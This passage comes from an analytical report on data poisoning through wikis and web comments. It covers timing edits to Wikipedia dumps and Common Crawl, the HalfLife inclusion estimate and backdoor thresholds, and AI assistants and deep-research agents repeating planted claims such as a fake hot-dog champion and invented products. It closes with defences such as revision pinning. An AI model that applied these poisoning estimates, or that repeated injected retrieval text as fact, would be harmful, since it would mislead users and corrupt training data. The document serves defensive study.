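After the incident, Mapbox suspended the system that assigned review tasks and stopped all map updates while it audited the process. It also planned to have more than one person review a change, make reviewers more effective, and give more weight to the effect on customers when setting service targets. A second reviewer should catch many slips, but two people looking at the same screen may make the same mistake. Mapbox did not announce a check for later reverts, which would have let it benefit from the volunteers'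 corrections.

### Old copies after a repair

OpenStreetMap's own map images had a similar problem in April 2024, when they still showed vandalism that editors had already reverted in the data. In the forum thread *The "OSM Standard tile layer" looks wrong (white lines, abusive comments etc.)*, an operator described setting the network that delivers the images to treat everything drawn before 5 a.m. GMT on 10 April as out of date. That cutoff was after the revert.

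Ruling out images by age made it unnecessary to search them for offensive words. However, an overloaded server could still supply an old image, and a user's browser might have kept one. The method also works only if the operator knows when the repair happened and can replace everything older.

An outdated copy may undo a repair at the source. *Map Validation at Facebook* (Yunzhi, 2021) describes how Facebook checked OpenStreetMap data for its own maps and sent corrections back to the project. A commenter pointed to one set of these corrections that seemed to have restored a fake name, and guessed that Facebook had compared the map with an old copy. If the guess is right, the correction put the fake name back on the live map, where other companies could copy it a second time.

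### The false biography of John Seigenthaler

In a well-known case from 2005, false text from Wikipedia remained in circulation after it was corrected. On 26 May, someone without an account posted a short biography of John Seigenthaler, a retired newspaper editor. It falsely claimed that he had briefly been suspected of involvement in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy.

The Signpost's *Retired journalist complains about false biography* (2005) reconstructed the page's history. An editor corrected a misspelled word three days later, and then nobody touched the article for almost four months. Few other articles linked to it. On 23 September a user replaced the text with Seigenthaler's official biography, and on 7 October an administrator deleted the false revisions.

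Seigenthaler (2005), in *A false Wikipedia 'biography' sparks reflection*, wrote that the biography was on Wikipedia for 132 days. That figure includes the time up to the deletion, which he dated to 5 October, but the live page had stopped showing the false text after 120 days.

Answers.com and Reference.com, two sites that republished Wikipedia's articles, kept showing the biography for three weeks after the deletion, which was nearly five weeks after the correction on the live page. Representatives of both told Seigenthaler that their computers copied Wikipedia word for word, without any check on whether it was true. Both sites removed the text at his request.

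Even deleting the false revisions from Wikipedia's page history made no difference to the copies, which the two companies stored themselves.

| Copy | False text live at the source | False text live in the copy after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia's maps, 2018 | Up to 2 hours | Up to about a day and a half |
| Mapbox's map, 2018 | Up to 2 hours | 4 hours, starting 20 days after the edit |
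| Answers.com and Reference.com, 2005 | 120 days | Nearly 5 weeks |

A site that copied Wikipedia only once a month would still have picked up the biography. Most daily copies would have missed the New York label because it was live so briefly. Both remained in copies for weeks after the originals were fixed, because the companies that held the copies did not promptly apply the corrections.

### Differences from an AI index

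There is no evidence that either person timed an edit to get it copied. The man who later admitted writing the Seigenthaler biography called it a joke on a colleague. The New York vandal made dozens of offensive changes at once, which made a reviewer more likely to notice and reject them.

The copies were also maps and reference pages, where people could see the mistakes for themselves. Even so, about three hours passed before a customer reported the slur to Mapbox, and Seigenthaler learned of the two copied biographies only because his son came across them. People see a false sentence in an AI index only if they ask a question that retrieves it, and even then it may be reworded in an answer that also contains true statements. An operator who waits for complaints, as Mapbox in effect did that morning, could easily take much longer than four hours to remove it.

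## Web crawls for training data: Common Crawl and the HalfLife estimate

Language models learn mostly from general web crawls, which mix wiki articles with blogs, shops and news sites. Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation, publishes a new crawl about once a month. According to Graf and colleagues, its pages make up 97% of the documents available in the training collection Dolma 3 and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb.

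A planted sentence is less likely to reach training data through a web crawl than through a dump. The crawler may never visit the page, or may visit when the sentence isn't there, and developers discard much of what it collects. Graf and colleagues estimated how much text is lost after the crawler's visit, using comments that strangers leave on web pages. Their method, HalfLife, does not cover how long a comment must stay up for the crawler to find it.

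### When the crawler visits

A dump run copies every article on a wiki, while a crawl copies a selection of pages from across the web over several weeks. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, report that the August crawl ran from 7 to 20 August and collected 2.14 billion pages. About a third came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited.

Crawls start on different days of the month. Common Crawl's *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) gives 10 April as the first day, and Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) gives 2 June. The number of pages also varies, which Common Crawl attributes to the supply of starting addresses, its rules for revisiting pages and operating problems.

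Knowing the dates of a crawl would help an editor only a little. Suppose someone edits an English Wikipedia article on the first day of a two-week crawl, and the crawler reaches the article at a random moment during that time. If the revert curve from the frontrunning study keeps falling at the same rate after the first day, the edit has about a 6% chance of being live when the crawler arrives. With one visit a month and no knowledge of the dates, the chance is about 4.5%. By comparison, an edit made an hour before a dump copies the page has a 32% chance of still being live when it is copied.

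Those figures also assume that the crawler visits the article that month. Common Crawl (2026) says its software estimates how fast each page changes and returns to slow-changing pages less and less often, which leaves more time for new and frequently changing ones. One site owner reported in Search Engine Journal that the July crawl contained 42 of the site's 97 listed pages, and that one article on the site had been in only one of the last twelve crawls.

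For a wiki page that the crawler visits once a year, the same extended curve gives a randomly timed edit about a 1.8% chance of capture. However, damage probably lasts longer than average on quiet pages, which the crawler visits least. If it copies a bad revision of such a page, it may not fetch a corrected version for many months. Even then, the bad copy may remain in the training data, because developers often combine several crawls. Cheng and colleagues found that RedPajama contains old copies of Wikipedia pages for this reason, alongside a much newer dump.

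Carlini and colleagues discuss Common Crawl in an appendix to their 2023 paper but give no timing for individual pages. They mention roughly monthly re-crawls and focus on expired domains rather than timed edits. Attacks through expired domains are also delayed, because the crawler appeared to give lower priority to domains that had stopped responding. Carlini and colleagues also point out that nobody moderates the web as a whole.

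### How much of Wikipedia is in a crawl

Common Crawl collects many Wikipedia pages, despite the ban on scraping that Carlini and colleagues described. It counted 4,326,288 pages from wikipedia.org in its December 2025 crawl, more than from any other domain except blogspot.com. Another 1.4 million came from Fandom, which hosts wikis for fans of games, films and books, and 1.1 million from Wiktionary. Common Crawl says that its crawler obeys robots.txt, the file that specifies what crawlers may fetch from a site, so Wikipedia's file evidently allows the crawl.

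One crawl still contains only part of Wikipedia. The pages came from about 4.26 million different addresses on 368 hosts, mostly language editions and their variants. The English edition alone has about 7.2 million articles, so even if every address had been an English article, the crawl would have included only about 60% of them.

The share across all crawls must be higher, because the crawler skips pages it considers fresh enough. Common Crawl counts the skipped pages but so far publishes the count only in a test version of one of its indexes. Three of its engineers have modelled how successive crawls overlap. A model that treated all domains as equally likely to reappear did not fit the data, and one with a persistent core of domains and a changing remainder did better. Their model covers whole domains, so it does not give the chance that a particular wiki article is in a particular month's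 crawl.

### From a comment to a training document

HalfLife multiplies three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The first is the chance that a crawled page lets outsiders add text. The second is the chance that the added text is still there after software converts the page to plain text. Graf and colleagues call this "captured", but the term doesn't refer to whether the text was live when the crawler visited. The third is the chance that the document then passes the filters developers use to clean training data.

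To avoid harming real sites, the researchers posted nothing on them. They took pages that Common Crawl had already collected, replaced the comments with test text averaging 37.5 words, and ran the result through the cleaning steps used for Dolma 3.

| Stage | What it checks | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the page | Signs of a comment system on 181,857 crawled pages | 3.4% |
| Text extraction | Whether the test comment is in the plain text | 71.9% |
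| General filters | Blocked addresses, length, odd symbols, repetition | 28.8% |
| Language filter | Whether the document is in English | 40.4% |
| Quality filter | A score from a trained classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages | | 0.13% |

The last three stages together let through 5.5%. The paper's introduction gives the overall result as 0.15%, but the published factors multiply to 0.13%.

Most of the loss is due mainly to the page rather than the comment, because the filters accept or reject whole documents. A comment on a Spanish recipe page, for example, is removed along with the page. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had an AI model repeatedly rewrite the comments using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

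HalfLife can also rule out a route. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages. Common Crawl stores a page as the server first sends it, before a browser runs the scripts that fetch the advertisements.

The first factor is the least certain because it counts pages with signs of a comment system, even if not everyone can comment on them. In a separate breakdown by platform, only about 23% of pages with comments had forms that worked without an account. The researchers acknowledge that server defences, which they could not see, may also block automated comments.

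That breakdown does not fit the 3.4% either. It lists 372,883 pages with comments, from 100 of the crawl's archive files. The August 2026 crawl had about 21,400 pages per file. At that rate, 100 files would hold about 2.1 million pages, and 17% of them would have comments. The paper does not explain the difference. If 17% is right, the overall result would be about five times as high, but counting only open forms would cut it to less than a quarter.

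### Comments that moderators remove

In HalfLife, "survival" means getting through extraction and filtering, and does not include staying on the page until the crawler comes. The researchers replaced only comments that were live at the time of the crawl, so the calculation excludes any that a moderator had already deleted.

The survival function S(t) belongs between the first two factors:

P(include) = P(injectable) × S(t) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

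Here t is the time between posting the comment and the crawler's visit. Outsiders can't predict that visit precisely, so the average of S over the possible waiting times is more useful than its value at one moment. If a site requires approval before showing comments, S is below 1 from the start.

Graf and colleagues' 0.13% amounts to setting S at 100%. That may be nearly right for an abandoned blog, but far too high for a newspaper with paid moderators. They offer no data on how quickly sites remove unwanted comments. The next table shows how much removal speed could matter. Its last row uses the 4.5% calculated above for English Wikipedia edits and monthly visits. This row is only an illustration, since most sites have no equivalent of Wikipedia's patrollers for comments.

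| Comments still live when the crawler comes | Chance of inclusion per page attempted | Pages attempted to get 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (HalfLife) | 0.13% | 192,000 |
| 50% | 0.065% | 385,000 |
| 10% | 0.013% | 1.9 million |
| 4.5% | 0.006% | 4.3 million |

Multiplying by an average assumes that removal is unrelated to the other factors, which is doubtful. For example, sites that never delete spam may fill up with it and then fail the quality filter.

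### Why 250 documents

The target of 250 documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Graf and colleagues report that this many could plant a backdoor (a hidden fault that a trigger phrase sets off), regardless of the size of the model or dataset. If this holds for larger models, adding more clean data does not reduce the threat.

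At 0.13%, 250 documents would take about 192,000 attempted pages, within the range of 100,000 to 1 million that Graf and colleagues give. However, an "attempted" page is any crawled page, and 96.6% of those have no comments. Only about 6,500 of the 192,000 would have a comment section, so the larger number overstates the work for an attacker who skips pages without comments. The estimate also leaves out moderation, which makes the attack look easier.

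A page with one planted comment is also not necessarily equivalent to one of the 250 purpose-built documents. Some developers improve their data by having a language model reword pages in the style of Wikipedia, which can remove planted text. When Graf and colleagues tested this, the trigger phrases in one type of attack survived 6.7% of the time, random gibberish 1.2%, and plain claims that one company was better than another 65.3%.

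### Wikipedia's share of the data

The Wikipedia section of Dolma 3 contains 0.067% of the documents. Graf and colleagues argue that comments offer more opportunity to plant text, since 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia.

The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents in the collection. If ordinary pages pass the filters about as often as pages with ordinary comments do, planting text on every page with comments would affect nearly 2% of the filtered documents, which would make the gap much wider than the paper suggests. Nobody could reach that upper limit, because it would require planting text on about 73 million pages in a crawl of 2.16 billion.

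Wikipedia's importance also depends on the dataset and on whether one counts documents or text. Carlini and colleagues report that it supplied 1.5% of the Pile, an older training collection. It also supplied all of WikiText, a smaller dataset for language models. Wikipedia articles are longer than many web pages, so a document count can understate their share of the text. The 0.067% also excludes Wikipedia pages collected through Common Crawl, which made up 0.2% of the December 2025 crawl before filtering, three times the share of the separate Wikipedia section.

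### What the comments did to trained models

Graf and colleagues trained models from scratch on web text from Dolma 3 mixed with planted passages that praised Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a new sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted passages did so slightly more than half the time.

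The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size, before and after instruction tuning (further training that teaches a model to follow requests).

| Planted share of training tokens | 65 million, before | 65 million, after | 1.3 billion, before | 1.3 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
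| 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Even the smallest dose clearly affected the largest model before tuning, but tuning removed most of the effect. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the increase, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The test used only 20 held-out examples for each pair of companies, so the two or three points left in the largest model could be noise.

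The passages in these tests looked like chats between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Passages without question and answer labels worked about as well before tuning, but after tuning their effect in the largest model was slightly below zero.

These results don't show that large models are safe, because the largest model tested is very small by current standards and the researchers used only one tuning recipe. Zhang and colleagues found that some planted faults persisted after tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

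These doses were also much larger than 250 comments. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a 0.001% dose is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 passages of 37.5 words. At a success rate of 0.13% per page, planting that many would take attempts on about 8 million pages. The experiment does not show that 250 comments would change how favorably a model describes Boeing. Souly and colleagues' result concerns backdoors, and a general preference may need far more text because the training data also contains much ordinary writing about both companies.

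### From comments to wiki pages

The later stages of HalfLife apply to wikis too, but the percentages would differ. Extraction software tries to keep a page's main text, which includes any false sentence planted in an article, so more than 71.9% of such sentences would probably survive that step. Developers often train quality filters to favour writing that resembles Wikipedia, so an English Wikipedia article containing a planted sentence should pass far more often than the average page with comments. Graf and colleagues did not test this.

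The 3.4% figure does not apply to wikis, because the researchers were evidently counting places to comment, while most wiki pages let visitors edit the article itself. The platform breakdown includes only 1,131 pages that run on MediaWiki, Wikipedia's software. If the December crawl had 100,000 archive files, as the August 2026 one did, the 100 files in the breakdown should have contained about 4,300 pages from Wikipedia alone.

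Removal matters more on wikis, where patrollers and bots undo obvious damage within minutes, than on a neglected blog, where a comment might stay for years. On a wiki, S(t) could easily be the smallest factor in the product for crude vandalism and one of the largest for a plausible false claim. In Magnus's 2007 test, 58% of such claims were still live after two days.

Some defences against planted comments would not help on a wiki. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comment sections before training, but users write the entire wiki article. Carlini and colleagues raise the possibility of trusting only material that appears on many sites, but other sites often republish Wikipedia's text and can copy a false sentence along with the rest of the article.

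Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added text as riskier, an approach that suits wikis better. A sentence that is in one crawl but missing from the next may well have been reverted. But the check needs two crawls of the page, and the second could come a year later for a quiet article.

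## Live search by AI assistants: a fake champion and the deep-research study

Common Crawl may not return to a quiet page for a year, but a search engine can pick up a change within minutes. When an AI assistant searches the web, the search engine typically sends it a list of pages with short extracts from stored copies. The assistant can answer from the extracts or open some of the pages. Planted wiki text can therefore reach users the same day and keep reaching them after editors have removed it.

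### Three clocks

Suppose someone adds a false sentence to a wiki page at 10:00. A search engine copies the page at 10:20, and the sentence appears in its index at 10:30. An editor reverts the edit at 11:00, but the search engine doesn't copy the page again until 16:00, and the correction reaches the index at 16:10.

The sentence's life on the page is one hour. The indexing delay, from the edit to the sentence's appearance in the index, is 30 minutes. The removal delay, from the revert to its disappearance from the index, is five hours and ten minutes. Together they determine how long users can find the sentence:

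time in the index = life on the page + removal delay − indexing delay

In this example, that is five hours and 40 minutes. If the two delays were equal, the sentence would be in the index for exactly as long as it was on the page.

The search engine had already copied the false sentence, so it would have entered the index at 10:30 even if an editor had reverted it at 10:25. A user who asked at 10:15 would have received an answer from the old, correct copy, but someone asking at noon might have received the false sentence unless the assistant opened the live page and read the corrected text.

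The survival function covers both users. If someone asks a question q hours after the edit, and the index's copy of the page is a hours old, then

P(in the index) = S(q − a)

as long as the copy is newer than the edit. If it is older, the probability is zero. For an assistant that opens the live page, a is zero and the probability is S(q). An old copy protects users just after a bad edit, but exposes them for longer after the revert.

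### Brief edits in search results

On 31 May 2018, someone added "Nazism" to the list of ideologies in Wikipedia's article on the California Republican Party. An editor removed it within a minute, but Poynter (2018) reports that Google had already picked it up and showed it in search results.

This could have been a coincidence. If Google had copied the article once an hour, an edit that lasted a minute would have had about a one in 60 chance of being copied. Wikipedia gets enough vandalism for that to happen to some edits. Or Google may have been following changes to the article as they happened, in which case it could have picked up almost any edit, however brief. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

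Vandalism of the article "Black Tom" lasted six minutes, from 00:13 to 00:19 on 20 February 2022. According to flyingpenguin's *Wikipedia Vandalism on “Black Tom” Entry* (2022), the search engines DuckDuckGo and Qwant were still showing the vandalized text on 4 March, about 12 days later. Google and Bing appeared unaffected, though they could have shown the text earlier and already dropped it.

In the most recent case, on 12 August 2026, someone edited Wikipedia to say that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had died. The edit was live for about 41 minutes, and Google Search displayed the false date of death, according to tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died*. Google removed it the same day, but the exact time isn't public. In *The correction runs on a different clock*, onyxdigital writes that the AI of Brave, another search company, repeated part of the claim. About a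 third of the reverted edits in the frontrunning study lasted at least 41 minutes.

Older reports describe Google taking about a day to drop Wikipedia vandalism. In *Google caches serious vandalism for a relatively long time*, the Wikipedia user jeh described two such incidents in one week. Search Engine Land covered an insult in the article on George Washington and predicted that Google would take about another day to drop it.

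| Vandalized page | Live on Wikipedia | In search results |
|---|---|---|
| Two prominent articles | Minutes | A full day on Google |
| George Washington | At least a day | On Google, with about another day expected after the repair |
| California Republican Party, 2018 | Under a minute | On Google |
| Black Tom, 2022 | 6 minutes | Still on DuckDuckGo and Qwant after 12 days |
| Sam Altman, 2026 | 41 minutes | On Google until some time the same day |

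These cases show what can happen, but they can't provide an average for either delay. People wrote about them because a search engine had copied the vandalism, and nobody reports the many bad edits that search engines miss. Long removal delays are also more likely to attract attention than short ones.

Some false search results that resemble Wikipedia vandalism do not come from Wikipedia. News reports said that vandals had changed a second AI executive's Wikipedia biography on 13 August and that Google had again shown a false death date. onyxdigital read six months of edits to that article and found no such change.

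### Several copies in one company

One company can hold several copies of the same page, each with its own delays. A vandal changed the Hungarian Wikipedia's article on the footballer Alexandre Pato, and editors took about three weeks to restore it. That edition shows logged-out visitors only the last version a reviewer has approved, but this protects an index only if its operator copies that version. Google's information panel used the vandalized text, which no reviewer had approved, while the ordinary search result beside it used the approved version, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Google uses unsighted version of the page*.

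Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its ordinary results, have also lagged behind those results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Index Serving Delayed Compared To Web Results* describes sites that still appeared in AI Overviews after Google had removed them from ordinary search. One of the links disappeared later that day. Reverted wiki text could linger in the same way, though these cases involved penalized or blocked sites.

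Google has some protection against Wikipedia vandalism, which its spokesman Danny Sullivan called imperfect in March 2020 without giving details, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2020). Anyone with a Google account can also report an outdated search result through Google's *Refresh Outdated Content tool* by entering a word or two that appear in the extract but no longer on the live page. This could speed up removal, but only after someone notices the problem. People who see the false sentence only in an AI answer may not know which page to report.

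### A hot-dog champion in under a day

In February 2026 a journalist published a joke page on a personal website, claiming to be the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters and citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the claim, according to the journalist's account, quoted in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). Anthropic's chatbot Claude did not repeat the claim as fact. dev.ua's *BBC journalist hacks ChatGPT and Gemini in 20 minutes* identifies the journalist as Thomas Germain.

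Despite Schneier's title, the speed suggests live search rather than training, because companies don't normally train and release new models within a day. A comment under his post suggests an even shorter delay. He published the post at 7:01 a.m., and at 10:42 a reader quoted an answer from the chatbot Grok that mentioned the post. But Schneier's blog is well known, and search engines may take much longer to detect a change to an obscure wiki page.

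Germain's page was not on a wiki, so no other editor could revert it. The test therefore puts an upper limit on the indexing delay in one case, but it doesn't show how long planted text would survive on a wiki.

Publicity later changed the answers. When Gizmodo pressed ChatGPT for real information, the chatbot called the hot-dog claim false and linked to coverage of the stunt. New pages can correct an assistant's answer even if the original page stays up, but they don't always. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, tested several models on false claims circulating online, and some models repeated claims that Full Fact had already published articles about.

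### A championship that nobody checked

In early 2025 Ron Stoner, a security engineer, added a paragraph to Wikipedia's article on the card game 6 Nimmt!, claiming to have won the world championship in Munich. The paragraph cited only a website that Stoner had set up, which carried an invented press release about the victory. Several AI assistants later named Stoner as the champion.

Someone removed the paragraph within minutes of Stoner publishing an account of the test in April 2026, after the false title had been on Wikipedia for more than a year. The Register's *Yet another experiment proves it's too damn simple* (2026) covered the story on 29 April.

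The paragraph stayed up so long that timing hardly mattered. A search engine could have taken weeks to copy the article and still found the paragraph there. If Stoner added it by the end of March 2025, it was also live for more than 20 of Wikipedia's scheduled dumps. Stoner warns that models trained on those dumps could keep the claim, but the test covered only assistants that searched the web.

Editors quickly removed the paragraph once they knew about it, but until then it went unnoticed, as did many of the subtle falsehoods in earlier experiments. One success can't show how often such claims survive, especially since Stoner would have had much less to report if an editor had removed the paragraph on the first day.

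How much the Wikipedia edit contributed is also unclear. The assistants could find the claim on both Wikipedia and Stoner's website, and Stoner did not test the website alone. Germain's page fooled several chatbots without a supporting claim on Wikipedia, so Stoner's website might have been enough. Removing the Wikipedia paragraph left the website in place. Stoner also did not measure how soon the assistants first repeated the claim or how long they continued after the removal.

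Stoner chose the game partly in the belief that it had no world championship, so no true answer would compete with the false one. But the game's publisher appears to have held one every year since 2024. If so, the assistants that accepted the fake champion also missed a real one.

As one defence, Stoner proposes distrusting recent Wikipedia additions whose only source is a newly registered website. A filter that checked only edits from the past month would have missed the planted paragraph for most of the time it was on Wikipedia. Comparing the edit date with the website's registration date would work better, because the gap between them stays the same however long the claim stays up.

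### Simulated additions to pages that agents already read

Stoner's method left a falsehood where readers could find it for over a year. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (May 2026) avoided this by changing search results only in a simulation. In the paper, Tingwei Zhang, Harold Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech studied agents that run many searches and then write a cited report.

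The deep-research study used 176 questions on 11 topics, such as how to cancel an internet contract or which dating app to choose. The researchers drew these from a larger set they had designed to find pages where users post their own material. They first ran the questions without any changes and found that the same pages came up repeatedly. One page could appear for as many as 48% of the questions on its topic, so a single addition to that page could affect many reports.

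They then chose one frequently retrieved page for each question and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business. Whenever a search returned that page, their software attached the words to its extract before passing it to the agent. If the search didn't return the page, the agent never saw them. The researchers tested three openly available agents:

| Result with one altered page | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
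|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the altered text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the invented product, if the text was returned | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Report named the invented product, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The last row best measures overall success, and it fits the 20% to 40% that Triedman estimated in an interview with Indicator. A citation alone is a weaker result, because a report can cite the altered page for something true without mentioning the product.

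Success also depended on the topic. When the agents saw the altered text, they named an invented roadside-assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model by current standards. Newer models may be harder to fool, although the hot-dog page still fooled several chatbots in 2026.

The researchers checked which sources commercial agents normally cited, but did not plant anything for them to find, because that would have meant altering the live web. Sites with user-written material made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's agent (three out of 748, one of them to Wikipedia).

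### How far the results apply to wikis

The paper does not give the number of altered pages on wikis, but there were probably few. Its published examples are from Reddit, a discussion site, and Medium, a blogging site. Wikipedia is grouped with Medium and several other sites under "Other UGC" (user-generated content). That category made up 5.7% to 8.6% of the user-written pages that the agents retrieved, so Wikipedia supplied at most about 1.6% of all the pages retrieved.

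The choice of questions explains much of this. People looking for a good brunch in Detroit want opinions, which Reddit has and Wikipedia mostly doesn't. Factual questions would probably lead to Wikipedia more often, but on those questions the planted text might have to compete with better sources.

Reddit blocked the agents from opening its pages, so they saw only the search extract, typically about 25 words long. The 13 planted words made up a large part of that extract. An agent can usually open a Wikipedia article, where the same words would be among hundreds or thousands of others.

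A second experiment comes closer to that situation. The researchers altered up to three pages per question and added about 130 words to the end of each full Reddit discussion. The agents named the invented product in 18% to 31% of all runs, so placing the planted text within a longer page did not stop the attack. But an agent that opens the live wiki page after a revert will not see the planted text there, even if the search index still contains it.

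None of the paper's defences used reverts. The researchers tried blocking eight sites, including Reddit and Wikipedia, which lowered the average quality score for Co-STORM's reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that this score may not reflect the loss of useful personal experience. Filters that look for unnatural wording did worse, because the planted text was more fluent than what people usually write on those sites.

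### Adding survival to the result

The researchers state that they measured neither how long planted text would survive moderation nor how long a search engine would take to index it. In the simulation, the text was in place for every question. On a real wiki, the chance of success also depends on whether the text was live when the search engine copied the page:

P(named in a report) = S(q − a) × P(returned) × P(named, if returned)

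The study estimated the product of the last two factors at 22% to 37%, which equals the final result only if S is 100%. The next table multiplies that range by survival rates from Wikipedia, assuming the search engine makes its latest copy an hour or a day after the edit and someone then asks the question.

| Survival data | Edit to copy | Still live | Named in a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, no removal | Any | 100% | 22–37% |
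| Magnus's plausible claims | 1 hour | 83% | 18–31% |
| Magnus's plausible claims | 1 day | 58% | 13–22% |
| Reverted edits, frontrunning study | 1 hour | 32% | 7–12% |
| Reverted edits, frontrunning study | 1 day | 10% | 2–4% |

Praise for an unknown product would look like advertising in an encyclopedia, and editors would probably remove it faster than Magnus's dull details about philosophers, so the lower rows are the better guide for text like that in the simulation. A plausible false fact would last longer, but the study did not test whether agents would repeat one. The factors may also be linked, as in the HalfLife estimate, because conspicuous text may be easier for editors to spot and more likely to appear in a report.

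These survival rates don't apply to Reddit, where most of the altered pages probably were. Reddit's moderators follow different rules, and a comment in an old discussion may attract little attention. The figures of 22% to 37% could be nearly right for such a comment but much too high for a Wikipedia edit.

The table gives the chance for one question, but the number of misleading reports also depends on how long the text stays in the index. Suppose 100 people a day ask agents about a topic, and a sentence planted on the relevant page stays live for 41 minutes. If the search engine's two delays are equal, about three people ask while the sentence is in the index, and probably at most one gets a report that repeats it. If the sentence stays in the index for 12 days, as the "Black Tom" vandalism did on two search engines, 1,200 people ask, and 260 to 445 get such a report.

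## Does pinning a revision close the window?

Revision pinning ties each entry in an AI index to one numbered revision, so later edits to the page do not change the entry. Whether this keeps planted text out depends on how the operator chooses the revision.

The simplest choice is to pin the newest revision at the time of copying. A more cautious operator could pin the newest revision that has stood for at least H hours, or copy the page, wait H hours and apply any reverts trusted editors made in the meantime. An operator could also pin only revisions that a person has reviewed.

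The table compares these rules when the lead time d is one hour and H is 24 hours. It uses the revert curve from the frontrunning study and the ten invented edits, of which five last 5 minutes, three last 5 hours and two last 5 days.

| Which revision the operator pins | Chance of capture | Ten invented edits | Reverted edits, frontrunning study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest | S(d) | 50% | 32% |
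| The newest that has stood for a day | At most S(H) | 20% | 10% |
| The newest, with a day's later reverts applied | S(d + H) | 20% | 10% |
| The newest that a person has reviewed | Depends on the reviewer | Unknown | Unknown |

### Pinning the newest revision

Pinning a revision protects an assistant from later edits, which it could pick up if it opened the live page for every question. Suppose an operator copies the article about the small town on Monday and pins that revision. If someone adds a false sentence on Tuesday, an assistant that reads the pinned revision will not see it, however long it stays on the live page.

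But if someone added the sentence an hour before Monday's copy, the pin preserves it. The chance of capture is S(d), the same as for an ordinary snapshot. Pinning can also keep the sentence in the index longer, because an index that regularly refreshes its pages will pick up the revert at the next refresh, while a pinned entry stays the same until the operator moves the pin.

Cryptographic hashes have the same weakness, because a revision with a false sentence matches its own hash. They can also reject harmless changes, as Carlini and colleagues found with images. Of 3.3 million images in a collection first downloaded in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Hashes suit wikis better because the text of a stored revision normally stays the same, so a mismatch would be a real warning.

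### Pinning a revision that has stood for a day

An index can instead accept only text that has gone some time without a revert. Oprea (2023), in *Seminar in Computer Security*, gives this as a defence against frontrunning.

If the index adds each revision as soon as it is 24 hours old, an attacker gains nothing by timing an edit. The edit has to last a day no matter when it is made, so the chance of capture is S(H).

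With a monthly index, timing still makes some difference. An edit made an hour before the copy is too recent to qualify, but one made exactly 24 hours before has the best possible chance, S(H). For the ten invented edits this is 20%, compared with 2.7% for edits made at random moments in the month. Predicting the copying time to the minute adds little, though, because in the frontrunning study's data an edit is almost as likely to last 25 hours as 24.

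The operator also has to define "stood" carefully. Suppose a false sentence is live for 30 hours, and an editor reverts it two hours before the index takes the page. A program that looks for the newest revision to have been live for a day will skip the two-hour-old correction and pick the false version. The program must therefore exclude reverted revisions, and can then pin the older revision whose text the editor restored.

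If a revision had to remain the page's current text for 24 hours, an article that people edit every few hours might have no suitable revision for weeks. For such pages, it is more practical to take the newest revision that is at least 24 hours old, as long as nobody has since undone anything in it.

### Copying first and applying later reverts

Carlini and colleagues propose a hold period for the dumps. Wikimedia would copy each article, wait, and then apply any reverts and corrections trusted editors had made in the meantime before releasing the dump. With a hold of length H, the chance of capture would be S(d + H).

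Carlini and colleagues conclude that lengthening the window from five minutes to one day would reduce vandalism by a factor of five, because 90% of reverts would happen in time instead of 50%.

That comparison is based on an edit made five minutes before the copy, but their predictions of copying times were accurate only to within about an hour. For an edit made an hour before the copy, a one-day hold cuts the chance of capture from 32% to 10%. The same hold is much less effective against plausible claims like Magnus's, 58% of which would still get through.

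Lengthening the hold brings diminishing returns. If the curve kept falling as it did between one hour and one day, about 5% of the reverted edits would outlast a one-week hold and about 3% a 30-day hold. A hold also does little about damage that isn't timed to a snapshot. With monthly copies, a one-day hold lowers the capture rate for randomly timed invented edits only from 3.5% to 2.7%, because most of that risk comes from the two edits that last five days.

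Waiting is useless if nobody then checks for reverts. Mapbox, for example, published a slur weeks after OpenStreetMap's volunteers had removed it. Waiting also makes the index less current, and *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that outdated documents can lead a model to abandon an answer it would otherwise have got right.

Carlini and colleagues would count only changes by trusted editors, so that nobody could use the hold to delete good text. However, their 90% figure includes reverts by everyone. If an untrusted editor removes a false sentence and no trusted editor changes the page that day, the sentence stays in the copy. If this happened to one of the three invented edits that last five hours, the hold would let through three of the ten edits instead of two. An operator could reduce this problem by treating an untrusted editor's revert as a reason to extend the hold rather than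 to delete the text.

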